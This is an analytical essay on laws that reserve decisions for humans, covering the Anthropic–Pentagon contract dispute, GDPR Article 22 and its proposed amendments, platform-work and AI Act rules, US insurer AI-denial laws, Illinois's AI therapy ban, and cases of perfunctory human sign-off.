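A supplier can also write a limit into its contract. Anthropic's terms for the US military prohibited using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to remove its two limits. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". These included labelling the company a risk to the defence supply chain, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors.

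Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable, and did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but objected to letting a private company decide how the armed forces could use a lawful tool.

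The Pentagon is right that elected governments, not suppliers, should set the rules of war, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will be available. These are better reasons for ending the contract than for penalising the company, because a manufacturer may normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and a customer who disagrees can buy from somebody else.

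Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether the designations were legal.

Whatever the courts decide, a contractual limit is weak protection against autonomous weapons. It applies to one company's models and lasts only as long as the contract, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. OpenAI says its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends partly on the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon could loosen it by rewriting the directive.

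## Decisions about people that may not be left to a machine

Most laws that reserve a decision for a person concern jobs, money, medical care or policing. The broadest is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied across the EU since 2018. Newer laws are narrower and stricter. Each covers a particular decision, such as dismissing a driver or refusing to pay for an operation, and requires a person to make it.

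### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Suspending a claimant's housing support has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant effect, and the GDPR gives it as an example. Choosing which advertisement someone sees usually has neither effect.

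The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, also need either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

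Only the second exception is realistic for the benefits office. A claimant has no contract with the city, and her consent would hardly be free if refusing could leave her unable to pay the rent. The agent may therefore suspend payments on its own only if a law allows it. German social law, for example, lets an authority fully automate a decision unless something in the case calls for an official. This is sensible, but if no official reads the file, the software may have to detect the circumstances that call for one, such as the claimant's hospital stay.

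### Whether it is a ban or a right to object

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" these decisions, which sounds like a right a person has to invoke. On that reading, the office could let its agent suspend everyone's payments and bring in an official only for claimants who objected. If Article 22 is instead a ban, the office breaks the law with the first suspension, even if nobody complains.

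The CJEU held in SCHUFA that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This is the better reading, because many people never object, as happened in the Michigan fraud cases.

### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK used to restrict significant decisions by machine by default, but now allows most of them. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may make such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, which still need either explicit consent or a basis in contract or law combined with a substantial public interest.

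A British lender can therefore automate loan decisions without proving that it needs to. This is reasonable for a small loan, since a rejected applicant can ask for a review or try another lender. It works less well for benefits, because the safeguards help a claimant only after her payment has stopped, and only if she uses them. Her protection may also depend on which data the agent uses, since the stricter rule applies if it considers her disability, but the general permission applies if it compares only wages.

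### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would rewrite Article 22. A solely automated decision would be lawful "only where" one of the same three exceptions applied. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition into a permission with conditions. The change is smaller than EDRi's objection suggests, because decisions outside the three exceptions would still be prohibited.

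EDRi's other objection is stronger. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. Turki (2026) explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that, at present, the availability of an equally effective human alternative can count against the organisation. A strict reading of the current test would rule out nearly all automated lending, since a bank can always hire loan officers. But the proposal offers no new definition of "necessary", and a bank could argue that anything cheaper is necessary.

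The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has taken a middle position in its drafts. Its April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions but accepts the Commission's looser test for contracts. Its June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

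The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament was due to settle its own in February. That date may slip, because *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused over a split in its largest group, the European People's Party. The 2018 text remains in force until the two institutions agree. The looser contract test would make little difference to the benefits office, which has no contract with its claimants, but it could matter a great deal to banks, insurers and employers.

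### Suspending or dismissing a platform worker

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers people who get work through an app, including the self-employed. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any equally harmful decision. The exceptions in the GDPR do not apply, so a delivery company can't avoid the rule by asking riders to consent.

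The main justification for the directive is the worker's dependence on the platform. When a platform closes a driver's account, she loses her income that day, and the company holds all the evidence. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million in November 2024, partly over automated decisions about its riders. Its investigation followed the death of a rider in a road accident. The system had automatically sent him a message saying that his account had been deactivated for breaking the terms of service.

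The directive also requires platforms to ensure that their human overseers have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and it protects overseers from dismissal for doing that job. Platforms must give workers written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. Workers can request a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks.

The rule means the platform must pay staff to handle urgent suspensions at any hour. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, somebody has to be on duty to block the driver. A large company can afford a night desk, and the decision is serious enough to justify one.

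Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so courts have had almost no time to decide how much thought a human decision requires.

### Crime predictions and face matches

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits. "Solely" here refers to the evidence, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to the absence of a person. If software rates a man as a likely burglar because of his address, debts and number of children, a detective's review doesn't make the score lawful. The police first need verifiable facts that link him to a crime. The ban rests on the presumption of innocence, under which the state should judge people by what they have done.

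Where benefit fraud is a crime, the benefits agent could come close to this ban if it rated a claimant as a likely fraudster because of her nationality and family size. Comparing her declared income with payroll data is different because it starts from a fact about her conduct, even if the record turns out to be wrong.

Article 5(3) prohibits adverse decisions based only on a live facial recognition match. An officer who gets an alert may approach the person and check their identity, but may not arrest them based on the match alone, because two people can look alike and the match may be wrong.

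Article 14(5) requires more for remote biometric identification in general, including searches of recorded video. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Like the other high-risk requirements for listed uses, this will apply from 2 December 2027. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if requiring two would be disproportionate. This is a large gap because people in these fields can lose their freedom over a false match.

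The word "separately" is essential. If each checker misses 30% of false matches, both will miss the same false match only 9% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time when the second simply follows the first. Real checkers will probably fall in between, because a face that looks enough like the suspect's to fool one may well fool the other.

Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in January 2020 after software matched a shop's surveillance footage to his old driving licence photo and a security contractor picked him out of a photo line-up. The contractor had seen the thief only in the same footage, so the line-up added almost no evidence. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone because of a face match alone, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. This is a better safeguard than requiring a certain number of reviewers,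 because it requires evidence from another source, such as a phone record that places the suspect near the shop.

### Judges

The AI Act classifies software that helps courts interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, but it does not ban automated judges outright. Recital 61 states that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides how courts read a law but does not create a ban by itself. A court that wanted software to decide small claims would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR and respect the right to a fair trial.

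France has had a firmer rule since 1978. No court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing that evaluates their personality. A French judge therefore can't base a sentence on a personality score, even if she considers it carefully. The French rule limits the evidence she can use, unlike the recital, which protects her role. The recital is harder to justify by accuracy alone and depends more on the argument from dignity, particularly when the judgment could send someone to prison.

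### Refusals of health cover

US health insurers often decide, before or after a treatment, whether the treatment is medically necessary, and can refuse to pay if they think it isn't. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make the decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

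Several states followed in 2025, with important differences in wording.

| State | Law | Limit on a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1120 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity |
| Maryland | HB 820 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska | LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Texas | SB 815 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" |
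| Arizona | HB 2175 | A medical director must review each denial personally and use independent judgement |

Suppose software labels a back operation unnecessary, a doctor agrees after a quick look, and the insurer refuses to cover it. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the doctor's view was a second basis for the refusal. In Texas, the patient could argue that the software partly made the decision. Arizona's wording is the most useful because it describes what the doctor must do, which a court can compare with what she did.

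These laws exist because decisions about treatment require clinical judgement and going without treatment can harm patients. They also respond to a conflict of interest, since the insurer saves money when it refuses to cover care. A human reviewer doesn't remove that conflict, because the insurer pays the reviewer. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, so many American workers get no protection from them.

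The federal government uses a similar division in WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help assess requests for certain treatments, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. The companies earn a share of the savings from care they avert, which gives them a reason to prefer clinicians who agree with the software.

### AI therapy in Illinois

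Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bans some uses of AI in therapy and allows others only under supervision. A licensed therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. She may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions, even if she reads every transcript. Companies may offer therapy to the public only if a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials.

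The law extends the old principle that only people with a licence may practise therapy. Its main ground is safety, because a chatbot may reassure somebody who needs urgent help. For people who have no therapist, though, it is fairer to compare a chatbot with no treatment than with a good therapist. Heinz and colleagues tested a purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, in a 2025 trial with 210 adults. Symptoms among users with depression fell by about half on average, more than in a group on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the chatbot's messages during the trial, so the result supports supervised use more than unsupervised use.

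Illinois should therefore allow a service like Therabot under clinical monitoring, perhaps in stages, as in Utah's prescribing pilot. Current law would stop even a careful provider from offering it as therapy, while a general chatbot that never calls itself a therapist can probably keep discussing a user's depression.

### Why a machine may approve but not refuse

Several of these rules let software approve a request but allow only a person to refuse one. An insurer's program can approve an operation but must pass a doubtful request to a doctor. A delivery app can automatically restore a rider's account but not close it. German data protection law has a similar exception for insurers, which may decide a claim entirely by machine if they grant what the customer asked for.

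SB 1120 does not make clear whether a machine may approve care. Its ban covers denying, delaying and modifying care, but the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, which could include approvals. Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between approvals and refusals. Granting and refusing a benefit both have legal effects, so an office needs a legal basis even for automatic approvals. The EU's separate data protection law for police and prosecutors is more precise because it restricts automated decisions with adverse legal effects.

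The usual justification is that a wrong refusal hurts more than a wrong approval. Let *p* be the chance that a claimant is entitled to support, *H* the harm of wrongly refusing her and *C* the cost of wrongly paying her. Refusal causes less expected harm only if

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a wrong refusal is nine times as bad as a wrong payment, the office should refuse only when *p* is below 10%. That justifies a generous threshold, but software can apply one. To justify having an official decide, the office also needs a reason to think she would judge the doubtful cases better than the software. She may, because she can phone the claimant and learn that the wages belong to someone else.

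In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, since a mistake could leave an eligible person with nothing to live on during an appeal. The ruling is also a legal reason to give people more protection against losing a payment than against waiting for a first one.

The asymmetry between approval and refusal disappears when there isn't enough for everyone. If 300 people apply for one job, software that approves one of them has refused the other 299. The same is true of council flats and university places. Here an employer or authority can't treat approval as harmless, and a person has to review how the software ranks applicants.

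Approvals can also harm the person who gets them. A borrower may receive a loan she can't repay, and a benefits claimant may receive too much for a year and then have to repay thousands, perhaps with a penalty.

### Approving and refusing at the benefits office

Suppose the benefits agent handles 1,000 renewals a month, and the law allows it to approve them without an official. It approves 850 and passes the other 150 to officials. At 15 minutes each, the officials spend 37.5 hours on renewals instead of the 250 they would need for all 1,000, and the agent still can't take away anyone's money.

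The office has to define refusal broadly for this to work. If a claimant asks for €600 and the agent awards €450, it has refused her €150. If her payment stops while her file waits six weeks for an official, the agent has in effect suspended it. Existing payments should continue until an official decides, and the office should set a deadline for deciding new claims.

An official who receives only the 150 doubtful files knows that the agent declined to approve them and may start to assume they are all bad. The office can mix in some files that the agent would have approved, without marking them. It should also audit a sample of the automatic approvals. If the agent overpays a claimant who reported her income honestly, the office should bear the loss, since she had no way to spot the mistake.

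### Whether the rules produce only signatures

An organisation can obey any of these rules on paper by having an employee approve whatever the machine proposes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California law already required a physician to make such refusals, so requiring a human decision had not been enough. Cigna replied that its software was not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that patients had already received the treatment. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed parts of a lawsuit over the practice to continue.

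Patients have also sued UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long they need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the predictions to override the patients' doctors, while the company says the tool guides care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let their contract claims proceed but dismissed several others. Neither ruling decided whether the refusals of coverage were lawful.

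Four Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam to challenge the closure of their accounts after Uber's software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Turki reports that Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The case shows that a rule against automated decisions can apply even when a person has formally signed off. It applied here because Uber had to prove that the review was real.

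The proposed changes could make such cases harder to win. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the Commission's amendments to four earlier workplace disputes, including this one. According to the study, Uber would have had a stronger case because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. In another of the disputes, drivers had used their right to access their personal data to learn how Uber's systems affected their work. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could refuse such a request if it was made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment claim.

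The amendment on access may do more damage than the one to Article 22, since a worker who can't see the records can't show that nobody read her file. The EU's data protection authorities want companies to be able to refuse a request only if it was made with abusive intention, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The Council of the EU moved in that direction in June, but its draft also treats a request as abusive if the person intends to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and an employer might try to apply that to a worker preparing a lawsuit. The final text should state that looking for evidence of how one was treated is not abuse.

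Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated refusals to credit card applicants with good credit records. A regulator inspecting the benefits office could similarly check each suspension against a log of what the official opened, how long she spent on it and whether she contacted the claimant. If the log shows 300 suspensions in an hour, the office should have to restore the payments and decide the cases again.
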